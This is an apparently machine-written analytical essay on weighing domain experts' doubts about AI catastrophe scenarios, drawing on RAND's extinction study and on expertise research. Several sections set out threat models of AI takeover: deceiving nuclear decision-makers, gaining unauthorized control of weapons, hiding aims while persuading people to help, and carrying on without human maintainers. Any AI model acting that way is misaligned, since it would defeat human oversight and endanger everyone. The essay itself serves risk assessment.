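# How Much Weight to Give Biology, Manufacturing, Logistics and Military Experts on AI Catastrophe Scenarios

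## What is being judged, and by whom

Scenarios in which artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe usually require someone or something to do physical work, such as growing a pathogen, keeping factories running, moving supplies or firing weapons. People who do such work for a living often doubt that events could unfold as predicted, and anyone estimating the risk has to decide how much their doubt should lower the estimate. This is harder than a layperson's usual choice between experts who disagree, because these experts come from different fields and are often answering different questions.

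An exchange about engineered viruses in late summer 2026 is typical. The economics writer Noah Smith argued that a lone malicious person without laboratory training could use an AI system to start a pandemic that ends civilization. In *Here’s how we’re all going to die*, Smith (2026) put the chance that AI-enabled bioterror brings down civilization at about 10%, a figure he said was off the top of his head. He also considered the objections he hears most often, including that terrorists lack laboratory experience, and found none of them reassuring.

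*AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes at length a reply by Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on the computer and builds AI systems for protein design. Wilke allows that an AI-designed agent might one day kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people. He thinks an attack that kills millions is not a concern for at least a few decades, because there is a trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads, and nobody has done the basic science needed to get around it. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina put more weight on laboratory work. She wrote in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that AI mainly lowers the barrier to knowledge, while growing and handling dangerous pathogens will remain physical work for the foreseeable future.

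A *threat model* is a stated account of how AI could cause a given harm, including who or what acts, the steps involved and the means used. In Smith's, the actor is a malicious amateur and the means is an AI system. A *pathway* is one sequence of steps by which a threat model could come true, and most threat models have several. For instance, the amateur might learn the laboratory work with an AI system's help, or might get trained people to do it. An *insider*, or domain expert, has working experience in the field in question, as Wilke has in virus design. An *outsider* makes a forecast about a field without working experience in it, as Smith does about virology. The same person can be both, depending on the question. A vaccine manufacturer is an insider on growing viruses in bulk and an outsider on how armies guard their missiles.

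### How the public dispute stands

The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) points out that such views are common in the field. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave an outcome as bad as human extinction a probability of 5 to 10%, depending on the wording.

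Hubinger's post gives a number but no threat model, so a virologist who showed that one route to an engineered pandemic would not work would not contradict him. Jetelina relays a researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that humanity is wiped out by 2030, which probably combines Hubinger's figure with the shorter deadline that Coxon had mentioned. An insider who rejects that version is rejecting a bolder forecast than Hubinger's.

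People also read the same evidence in different ways. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five attempts to use its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company took the cases as evidence that worrying state actors do serious research of this kind and routinely get around its access controls, not as evidence of imminent threats "currently uplifted by Claude", its AI model. Jetelina took the same five cases to show that AI helps people gain knowledge faster but leaves every physical obstacle in place.

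Bettelheim and Owens also cite a poll of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Some 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. This broad judgment doesn't indicate how large the risk is, and experience in national security does not imply experience in a laboratory.

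Biologists disagree with one another. The virologist Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, mocks the "scenarios" of biosecurity as "speculative historical fiction about pathogens", which in her experience people bring out when they have no evidence. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience among the staff of SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and argue that a beginner's lack of practice is weak protection. Kaelber (2026), a structural virologist at Rutgers University who uses AI in his own bioengineering work, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He thinks AI tools already outperform experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that they cannot invent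 a virus from nothing or let anyone do without the biological supply chain.

### Four scenarios

Pandemics are only part of the subject. Insiders and AI forecasters disagree over at least four kinds of scenario.

In an *engineered pandemic*, people with AI assistance, or an AI system acting through people, make and release a pathogen worse than those in nature. Most of the attention has gone to novices. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that this is a mistake because mid-tier actors, who already have some skill, pose the greater danger. A biologist who says that a beginner could never manage it is addressing the threat from novices, but not the one Moulange describes.

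*An AI-run industry that no longer needs people* is a slower scenario. AI systems gradually come to run mines, power plants, factories and transport, until machines can maintain and extend the whole system without human labour. Whoever controls that system, whether a small group of people or the AI systems themselves, then no longer depends on everyone else's cooperation. Plant engineers and logistics planners tend to doubt the last stage, in which machines also handle breakdowns, missing parts and thousands of minor suppliers.

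*AI-aided war or seizure of weapons* covers two scenarios. In one, a government attacks because it believes AI allows it to disarm an enemy in a first strike. In the other, an AI system, or a small group that commands one, takes control of someone else's weapons. Officers and weapons engineers are the people to ask, because they know how much an armed force depends on crews, fuel, communications and orders that somebody has to confirm.

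The last kind involves *weapons based on technology that does not yet exist*. One example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life, which immune systems might fail to recognize. *From cyber-security to biosecurity* (2026), a magazine editorial, lists it among what AI may soon help people make. Mirror life has not been built, so nobody has working experience with it. This scenario therefore has no insiders in the strict sense, only scientists in neighbouring fields.

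### Capability claims and physical claims

Each of these scenarios combines two kinds of claim. A *capability claim* is about what an AI system can do or will be able to do. A *physical claim* is about what can be done with materials, machines, organisms, supply lines or armies, whether a human or an AI directs them. The table gives one of each for every scenario.

| Scenario | A capability claim | A physical claim | Insiders on the physical claim |
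|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | An AI system can do design work that once took years of training | A virus can be both very deadly and very contagious | Virologists, epidemiologists |
| Industry without people | AI systems can plan and supervise every job in a supply chain | Machines can repair and replace one another fast enough to keep going | Plant engineers, logistics planners |
| War or seizure of weapons | An AI system can break into military networks | The weapons will work without their usual crews | Officers, weapons engineers |
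| Technology that does not yet exist | AI can solve design problems that have defeated people | Nature permits such a weapon at all | Scientists in neighbouring fields |

Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes a recent experiment that involved both kinds of claim. Researchers had an AI model write complete sets of genetic instructions for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs produced working viruses when people built and tested them in the laboratory. The capability claim is that a model can write such instructions, and the physical claim is that a laboratory can turn them into something that replicates. Testing the physical claim took trained people with equipment.

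Many weak arguments move from one sort to the other without saying so. The same editorial reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model, succeeded at a third of the hardest data-analysis tasks that biology experts had put together, including some that none of the tested humans could do. It then says that AI may soon enable people to synthesize viruses. But the tests measured only work on data, and synthesis also takes hands-on work, materials and time. Wilke's argument moves in the opposite direction. He starts with a claim about biology, his own field, that nobody has done the experiments that would show a way around the trade-off. He concludes that the danger is at least a few decades off, but that also requires a forecast of how quickly AI will speed up such experiments, which his knowledge of viruses does not give him.

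The two sorts of claim also affect each other, because a gain in capability can shrink a physical obstacle without removing it. Kaelber gives the example of proteins that scientists design to bind to a chosen target. In 2022, about one design in a thousand worked; by 2025, with AI, about half did. Testing a single design may be no easier than before, but a team that once had to test around a thousand to get a success now needs to test about two. An insider's sense of how much work such a project takes can therefore become outdated even if every detail behind it is still correct.

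Few people can judge both halves of a pathway. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) relied on a roundtable of AI, biology and policy specialists to describe the risks where AI and biology meet. Kaelber names Wilke and another dismissive scientist, David Bellamy, as exceptions who know both AI and virus design, and he would count as one himself. Kaelber and Wilke still disagree, so expertise in both fields narrows the question but does not settle it.

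The label "AI expert" also covers people with quite different knowledge. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to share sub-goals such as self-preservation. Safety researchers knew the literature on such ideas well but were somewhat less familiar with the technical side of machine learning. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so the percentages are rough. Still, an expert at building protein models may have thought little about what an AI system with its own aims would do, and some people who specialize in that question may never have trained a model.

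Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, advise readers to examine the arguments and decide for themselves instead of deferring to experts. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, they treat the disagreement among AI scientists as a sign that the field is immature. Their advice is reasonable for arguments about how AI systems come to have goals, which a patient reader can follow. It works less well for physical claims. Most readers will have to rely on someone who has tried to grow a culture or run a factory without its maintenance crew, because nobody can find out whether these things will work by careful reading alone.

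### Terms for skill and forecasts

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to pass on in writing, such as a machinist's ability to hear that a cutting tool is about to fail. Jia and colleagues disagree with many other biologists about how much tacit knowledge a bioweapon would require. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet alone. If 20 of 100 beginners complete a procedure with the internet, and 30 of 100 complete it with both the internet and an AI system, the uplift is ten percentage points. Because uplift is only the difference, a dangerous task that beginners can already do without AI may show no uplift.

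The remaining terms concern forecasts. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a measured record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, perhaps a retired accountant who has predicted elections, epidemics and oil prices better than most competitors for several years. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. A *base rate* is how often something happens in a comparable set of cases. If 3 of 30 armed groups that sought a certain weapon obtained it, the base rate is 10%, and a forecast for the next group might start from that figure.

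A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When an expert says that a step is impossible, the ratio depends on the track record of similar experts. Suppose they say "impossible" about 90% of the time when a step really is impossible, but also 60% of the time when it later turns out to be feasible. The ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, so a person who had put the chance that the step is feasible at 50% should lower it only to 40%. If the experts said "impossible" for only 10% of feasible steps, the ratio would be 9 and the estimate would drop to 10%.

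### Two errors

It is easy to give an insider's doubts too much weight or too little. One error is to treat doubt about a single step as a verdict on the whole scenario. If a pathway depends on a step that cannot happen, that pathway is closed, but the threat model may include others. The error is understandable because the insider is often the only person in the discussion who has done the work, and the objection is concrete while the scenario is vague.

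Suppose one pathway has a 4% chance of ending in disaster and a second, which avoids the disputed step, has a 2% chance. An objection that cuts the first chance by 90%, to 0.4%, lowers the total from roughly 6% to 2.4%. That is still a large reduction, but it is about 60%, not 90%. Objections also vary in strength. "I don't see how anyone could do that" is a weaker claim than "no one could do that", although the two often sound alike in an interview.

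The opposite error is to dismiss the doubt because a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would find a way. This is attractive because people who said that AI would not manage some intellectual task have repeatedly been wrong. In his September essay, Smith cited an AI solution to one of the most important open problems in mathematics. Insiders also judge what is possible by watching human teams with human budgets, and a far more able planner might well see routes that those teams missed.

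A mathematical proof, though, needs no materials and no time to grow. Wilke says that people who expect AI to work out a deadly virus without long and expensive experiments have left science for religion. His language is harsh, but he has identified a real defect in the reply that AI "would find a way". That reply answers every physical objection equally well, so it cannot help anyone tell good objections from bad ones. It also leaves out how soon AI would find a way, at what cost, and with whose help, which any estimate of risk depends on. And it does not fit threat models like Smith's, in which an amateur has no superintelligence, only a model somewhat behind the best of its day.

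## Splitting a scenario into steps that different experts can judge

Nobody can check the claim that AI "would find a way" until someone describes a specific one. An expert's doubt can be just as vague. A virologist who calls an AI-made pandemic far-fetched may be thinking of the virus, the laboratory, or the amateur who would be working there. Once someone writes the scenario out as steps, each expert can judge the steps they know about and leave the rest to others.

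Surveys often don't split scenarios into steps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of various AI risks in a Delphi study, a format in which participants usually see a summary of one another's answers and can revise their own. According to a note to the results, people rating the same risk may have imagined different pathways to it. The averages may therefore mix answers to different questions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead lays out pathways in stages, so that people can assess each stage and look for ways to interrupt it.

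### The procedure

A usable pathway starts with an actor and ends with a defined outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts, in which people either weaponize a very powerful AI or lose control of one. The steps differ because a human attacker can act physically and has money but may lack the skill. The outcome also needs to be defined precisely, because a step that rules out human extinction may still allow a hundred million deaths.

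Each step should be specific enough for an expert to judge. Nobody has working experience of "AI disrupts the food supply", but a port manager can say something useful about the physical claim that a country's container ports could be stuck at half their normal traffic for six weeks. The claim that an AI system could get into the ports' scheduling software unnoticed is a capability claim, and it should go to people who test AI systems on computer networks. Some steps are neither physical nor capability claims, such as the claim that anyone would want the outcome. It is better to mark those as open than to give them to an expert who cannot judge them.

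The last part is to ask for a probability conditional on the earlier steps. The question for the port manager is: "Suppose an AI system has already taken over the scheduling software and nobody has noticed. How likely is it that traffic then stays below half for six weeks?" The manager can answer without believing that AI could take over the software. But the answer should reflect that an AI system that got so far unnoticed is probably more capable, or the staff less watchful, than the manager would otherwise assume.

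### RAND's extinction study

RAND, an American research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, did much of this for the most extreme outcome in its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, summarized it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One sound scenario would refute it. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

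The hypothesis held in the nuclear case. Even if an AI could launch all 12,000-plus warheads held by nine countries, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI might cause nuclear weapons to be used: a government builds it into the decision chain, it deceives the people in that chain, or it gains unauthorized control. The team's conclusion about extinction rested mainly on a physical claim about what the weapons can do, and did not depend on any of these routes being difficult.

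The team could not determine whether the pathogen scenario presents a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out, according to a passage of the report quoted in The Sociable. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and the team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Vermeer is less guarded in his article, where he calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. He writes that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, and that the main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off.

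Only the third case threatened the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make every year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. The physical claim holds, but the capability claim, that an AI could organize production on such a scale and hide it from international monitoring, is in doubt.

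Of the RAND study's three cases, one failed, one remained unresolved and one looked physically possible, so the study did not show that AI cannot kill everyone.

The pathogen case also shows how the steps divide among fields. The table sorts RAND's findings by the procedure above.

| Step | Kind of claim | Who can judge it | What RAND's team thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone or something aims to kill everyone | Neither (a claim about motives) | AI safety researchers, terrorism analysts | Necessary; they did not ask how likely |
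| Biology permits nearly 100% lethality | Physical | Virologists | Probably, with a combination of pathogens |
| AI gets the physical work done | Both | Laboratory staff, robotics engineers | Needs human helpers or generally capable robots |
| The disease spreads quickly worldwide | Physical | Epidemiologists | Possible |
| Isolated survivors die too | Physical | Military and logistics planners | The key limitation |
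| The AI keeps running as its maintainers die | Both | Power and data-centre engineers | Today's infrastructure would almost certainly shut down |

Wilke, the virus designer who expects the trade-off between deadliness and contagiousness to hold for decades, would presumably give the second and fourth rows much lower numbers than RAND's team did, at least for the near future. On those rows his estimate deserves more weight than theirs, because they are a physical scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. It deserves no extra weight on the last row, which is as far outside his field as theirs. The nuclear finding has somewhat more support, because an earlier catastrophic risk assessment by RAND (2024) also judged nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction. But two of the three team members also worked on that assessment, so it is largely not an independent check.

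The team concluded from the three cases that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing, and the ability to carry on without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that the project would fail if any of these were missing, though he considers it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

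The methods could also work together. The report notes that a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the places where people survived, and that a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. This weakens any conclusion based on judging each method alone, because a virologist and a nuclear physicist could both be right that their own weapon would leave survivors even though the two weapons together might leave none.

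The first of the four requirements is open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe requires neither hostility nor an explicit intention to harm, and could also come from organizational failure or from companies and states rushing AI into use. They count irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as catastrophes alongside extinction, which makes their thesis easier to defend than it would be for extinction alone. RAND claims that nobody would kill every human by accident with these three methods. That seems right for nuclear weapons and pathogens, because someone would have to go after the survivors, but it is less obvious for the gases. An AI running an industry that nobody could switch off might heat the planet for some other purpose, without regard for whether people survived.

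### The reply that losing control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply the following month. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Its main argument was that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because those who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by whatever means and over whatever period it chose.

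The two sides answered different questions. RAND asked whether an AI could kill every human by one of three methods, starting from a world where people are free to hide, resist and switch things off. The Observatory asked whether an AI could reach a position from which nobody could stop it. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, separates extinction from irrecoverable collapse and from global catastrophes that people survive, and RAND's finding on nuclear weapons concerns only extinction. The finding that 12,000 warheads would leave survivors is almost no evidence about whether people could lose control of an AI. The Observatory noted that RAND's report treats deception of nuclear decision-makers and unauthorized control of the weapons as serious risks.

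The reply is a valid objection to RAND's conclusion because it adds a scenario in which the hardest steps become easier. An AI that already governs does not need to hide its aims and can spend decades finding isolated communities. RAND's three cases therefore do not set an upper limit on the risk of extinction.

The reply is much weaker as an argument that the risk is high. The Dutch surrendered after a bombing raid, but they had also been fighting an invading army for five days, and the occupiers then relied on soldiers, officials and a working Dutch civil service. Britain was bombed more heavily and did not surrender. An AI would have to subdue every major power, and it would need people or machines to do what the occupiers' soldiers did. It would also have to meet the last of RAND's four requirements. If it meant to kill the people who maintain its power plants, it would first have to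 be able to manage without them, and manufacturing and logistics experts should judge whether it could. The reply replaces several doubtful physical steps with one large step, "AI takes control", which somebody still has to split up.

Some made-up numbers show how the two positions fit together. Suppose the direct routes that RAND studied add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction, the chance of losing control of AI is 5%, and extinction follows in 30% of those cases. Loss of control then contributes 1.5%, so the total is about 1.6%, and RAND's objections to the direct routes affect only a sixteenth of it. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 0.1% instead gets a total of 0.13%, most of it from the direct routes. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely loss of control is, and the 2025 extinction study offers little evidence on that.

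RAND has since taken up that step separately. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines emergency measures such as shutting down the whole internet. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would remain subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. That is true, but it does not show that a takeover lies outside those limits. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to this later work, points out that such safeguards, if they worked, would stop a human attacker with a superintelligence as well as an AI acting alone.

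### Chains and routes

When every step in a pathway has to happen, the probabilities multiply. Six steps at 50% each give 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, while six steps at 80% each give 26%. Someone who thinks each step is fairly likely, at 80%, should still expect the whole pathway to fail about three times out of four. Two people who put each step at 50% and 80% differ by a factor of about 17 on the whole pathway.

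Alternative routes raise the total probability. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95³, or 86%, which leaves a 14% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all three require the same unlikely breakthrough, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the total may be barely more than 5%.

### Why long chains come out too low

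In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

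One surprising result does not prove that a forecast was wrong, since things with a 2% chance do happen. But Silver concluded that his estimate was too low. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as writing that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Fortune (2016) reported that he had already moved to 12 or 13% by early January.

Yudkowsky used the case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his diagnosis that the most important error is multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. A candidate who has won the early states is stronger than he seemed in August, so his probabilities for the later stages should be higher.

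This error can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a future AI system is strong enough to pass each of six steps with 90% probability, and an 80% chance that it is weaker and passes each with 40%. Before anyone knows which it is, the chance of passing any given step is 50%, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Multiplying 50% by itself for six steps gives 1.6%. The correct figure is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, which is about 11%, or seven times as much. A system that has passed five steps is very probably the strong one, so its chance of passing the sixth is 87%, not 50%. Six experts who were each asked about one step, and told nothing about the others, could all correctly answer 50%, and multiplying their answers would still produce this error.

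Two other habits have the same effect. People hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, so they might give 80% to a step that is 98% likely. Over six such steps, that lowers the combined probability from 89% to 26%. The same caution can raise the estimate if people give 5% to a step that is impossible. People also list steps that a pathway doesn't need. RAND's team wrote that an AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots to spread a pathogen. A forecaster who remembers only the robots has added a step that an AI with money could avoid by hiring someone.

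Multiplying the steps' probabilities is still valid. Jeff Kaufman, whose many-step estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had also criticized, answered that his probabilities had been conditional all along, meaning that each one assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. Success at one step sometimes makes the next one harder. In RAND's pathogen case, the more people the disease kills, the less likely anyone is to keep the power on for the AI. An expert who gave the last step a high probability because data centres run reliably today would make the overall estimate too high.

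### Missing routes and vivid stories

A list of routes to catastrophe includes only those its writers thought of, and every missing route makes the total too low. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses several that RAND's study did not treat as separate cases, including swarms of tiny drones and self-replicating machines with no natural enemies. It agrees with RAND that a catastrophic nuclear winter seems unlikely with today's arsenals, but considers one much more likely if arsenals grew to many times their present size. It also notes that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. RAND's nuclear finding applies to about 12,000 warheads, and a forecast that runs to 2100 has to allow for that number changing.

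The remedy is to add a line for routes that nobody has thought of, with a probability and a reason for it. That probability must be allowed to be small, or the line just repeats "AI would find a way" and no insider could ever lower the estimate. Long lists of routes can also inflate the estimate. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a combined probability of about 40%. If the forecaster wrote 5% because it felt like a small number, when the right figure for each was 0.5%, the total should have been about 5%.

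Vivid detail also pushes estimates up. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) discusses the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler version of it. In an experiment in the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, although their scenario could not happen without the break itself happening. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to picture.

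A scenario about AI usually reaches the public as a story with a date, a laboratory and a culprit. Each added detail makes the story more convincing, even though it also makes it less probable. Readers who judge the story as a whole therefore tend to overestimate its probability, while analysts who split it into a dozen steps tend to underestimate it. Comparing the two estimates can reveal mistakes. If the story feels 20% likely but multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.5%, at least one of those probabilities is probably wrong, and it is worth finding out which.

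### What one "no" changes

Suppose again that there are three independent routes at 5% each, for a total of about 14%. If an insider says that a step used by only one route wouldn't work, ruling out that route completely lowers the total only to about 10%.

Now suppose that all three routes need the disputed step. A "no" that cuts each route's chance by 90%, to 0.5%, lowers the total to about 1.5%. If the step is impossible, the total is zero, plus any probability the forecaster has reserved for unlisted routes. If there is only one route, it needs every step, so a well-founded "no" to any of them lowers the whole estimate.

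It helps to identify the steps that several routes to extinction share before deciding which experts to ask. In the dispute over RAND's study, an expert on nuclear winter can rule out one route, but an engineer who knows what it takes to keep a power grid running without people can help assess nearly all of them, including the Observatory's.

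## Checking whether the expert's experience covers the question

Grid engineers know how to keep electricity flowing with a full staff, but few have had reason to find out how long the grid would last after everyone left. Before relying on an expert's doubt about a step in a scenario, it is worth checking how close that person's work comes to that step.

### Where experience produces good judgment

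In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment. Despite their opposing views, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses on newborn wards meet both conditions, and could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers fail the first condition because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help predict it.

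An expert's confidence is weak evidence that these conditions are met, since a wrong intuition feels much like a right one. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician whose predictions that patients would soon develop typhoid often came true because he was infecting them. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between.

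*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) attributed much of the disagreement about experts' reliability to the tasks researchers had chosen to study. Researchers who found experts unreliable had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while those who found them impressive had studied fields such as physics. The review found good judgment among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor judgment among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Grain inspectors judge something that doesn't change as they examine it, see similar loads repeatedly, and can find out whether a grade was right. Personnel selectors have to predict what people will do, and rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed.

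Shanteau listed professions whose experts judge well and professions whose experts judge poorly, and nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. The auditors' weakness with fraud is relevant to AI because many of the catastrophe scenarios also involve a person or an AI trying to get around the expert's safeguards.

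The two conditions matter most when an expert relies on intuition and says "that would never work" without being able to fully explain why, as often happens with tacit knowledge. But an engineer who calculates that a plant would need more power than the whole region generates doesn't need to have seen such a plant fail, and other people can check the calculation.

### Four insiders and their feedback

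A production engineer gets feedback on yield (the share of parts that pass inspection), stoppages and scrap. An engineer who predicts that a new line will take six months to reach full output finds out six months later whether that was right. The engineer has had no feedback on a factory whose planner is more capable than any human, or where an AI system watches every machine at once. The engineer's sense of which breakdowns are hard to fix also comes from working with human crews.

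A supply officer learns whether the fuel arrived, how late it was and how much went missing on the way. Kahneman and Klein say that warfare, like poker, is uncertain but regular enough for people to develop skill. But outside Russia and Ukraine, few serving officers have supplied a large army while an enemy of similar strength attacked its depots. An officer who has run convoys in a small war knows a lot about trucks and roads but less about supplying an army whose ports are under attack.

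Virologists get this feedback from assays, laboratory tests that show, for example, how well a virus infects cells. Results often come within days, and after some years a virologist has a good sense of how often promising designs fail. But that experience comes from research by people who were trying to publish and stay safe. It is of little use for judging an attacker who ignores safety rules, or for estimating how many people would try if the work became easier.

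The nuclear strategist is in the weakest position of the four. Exercises and past crises provide some feedback on procedures, and engineers have test data on the weapons themselves. But no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, and eight decades without one could reflect either reliable deterrence or luck. Predicting whether a leader would follow an AI system's advice to order a first strike is like making the long-term political forecasts that Kahneman and Klein consider practically impossible. Experts have done no better at those forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

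The same test applies to people who warn of AI catastrophe. An AI researcher gets feedback on training runs and benchmark scores, but none on machines far more capable than today's, and usually none on factories or viruses. So when a question falls outside a production engineer's experience, that is no reason to adopt the AI researcher's number instead. The researcher is usually guessing too, and an honest estimate in such cases is a wide range.

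According to Kahneman and Klein, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence, because they work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. If a survey asks an engineer whether a fully automated steel industry is possible, it should not count "I don't know" as a "no", because that answer doesn't express doubt about the possibility.

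### Trespassing in both directions

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) discusses experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Cases are harder when they involve hybridized questions, Ballantyne's term for questions that need evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, the question of what killed the dinosaurs draws on geology, climatology and several other sciences. Ballantyne thinks a specialist who recognizes such a question should usually either learn the other field or become less confident.

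Judging whether AI will make an engineered pandemic possible requires knowledge of both AI and biology. A biologist who puts the danger decades away, as Wilke did, is forecasting AI as well as biology. The AI researchers in Grace's survey who gave a probability of human extinction were also judging, at least implicitly, how pathogens, industry and armies behave. Some of them may have lacked the relevant expertise even within their own subject, since few machine-learning specialists in Field's survey knew the basic ideas of AI safety.

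Ballantyne examines three defences that experts might offer for trespassing on another field: that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own field settles the matter conclusively, and that their skills carry over. Biologists who dismiss AI scenarios tend to argue that their own field settles the matter. That is a good defence if a virus cannot be both very deadly and very contagious, because then no amount of AI would help. It fails if the only obstacle is that too few experiments have been done, since AI might speed those up.

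AI researchers who expect a superintelligence to overcome the obstacles biologists describe are in effect saying that the biologists have no relevant evidence. Other AI researchers treat laboratory work as one more engineering problem, which assumes that their own skills carry over. Psychologists have found such transfer unreliable. In a classic experiment that Ballantyne describes, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But in another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. A programmer can rerun a failed program within seconds and see every line of it, while someone whose cell culture has died may wait weeks to try again and may never learn what went wrong. Habits from one kind of work may therefore serve badly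 in the other.

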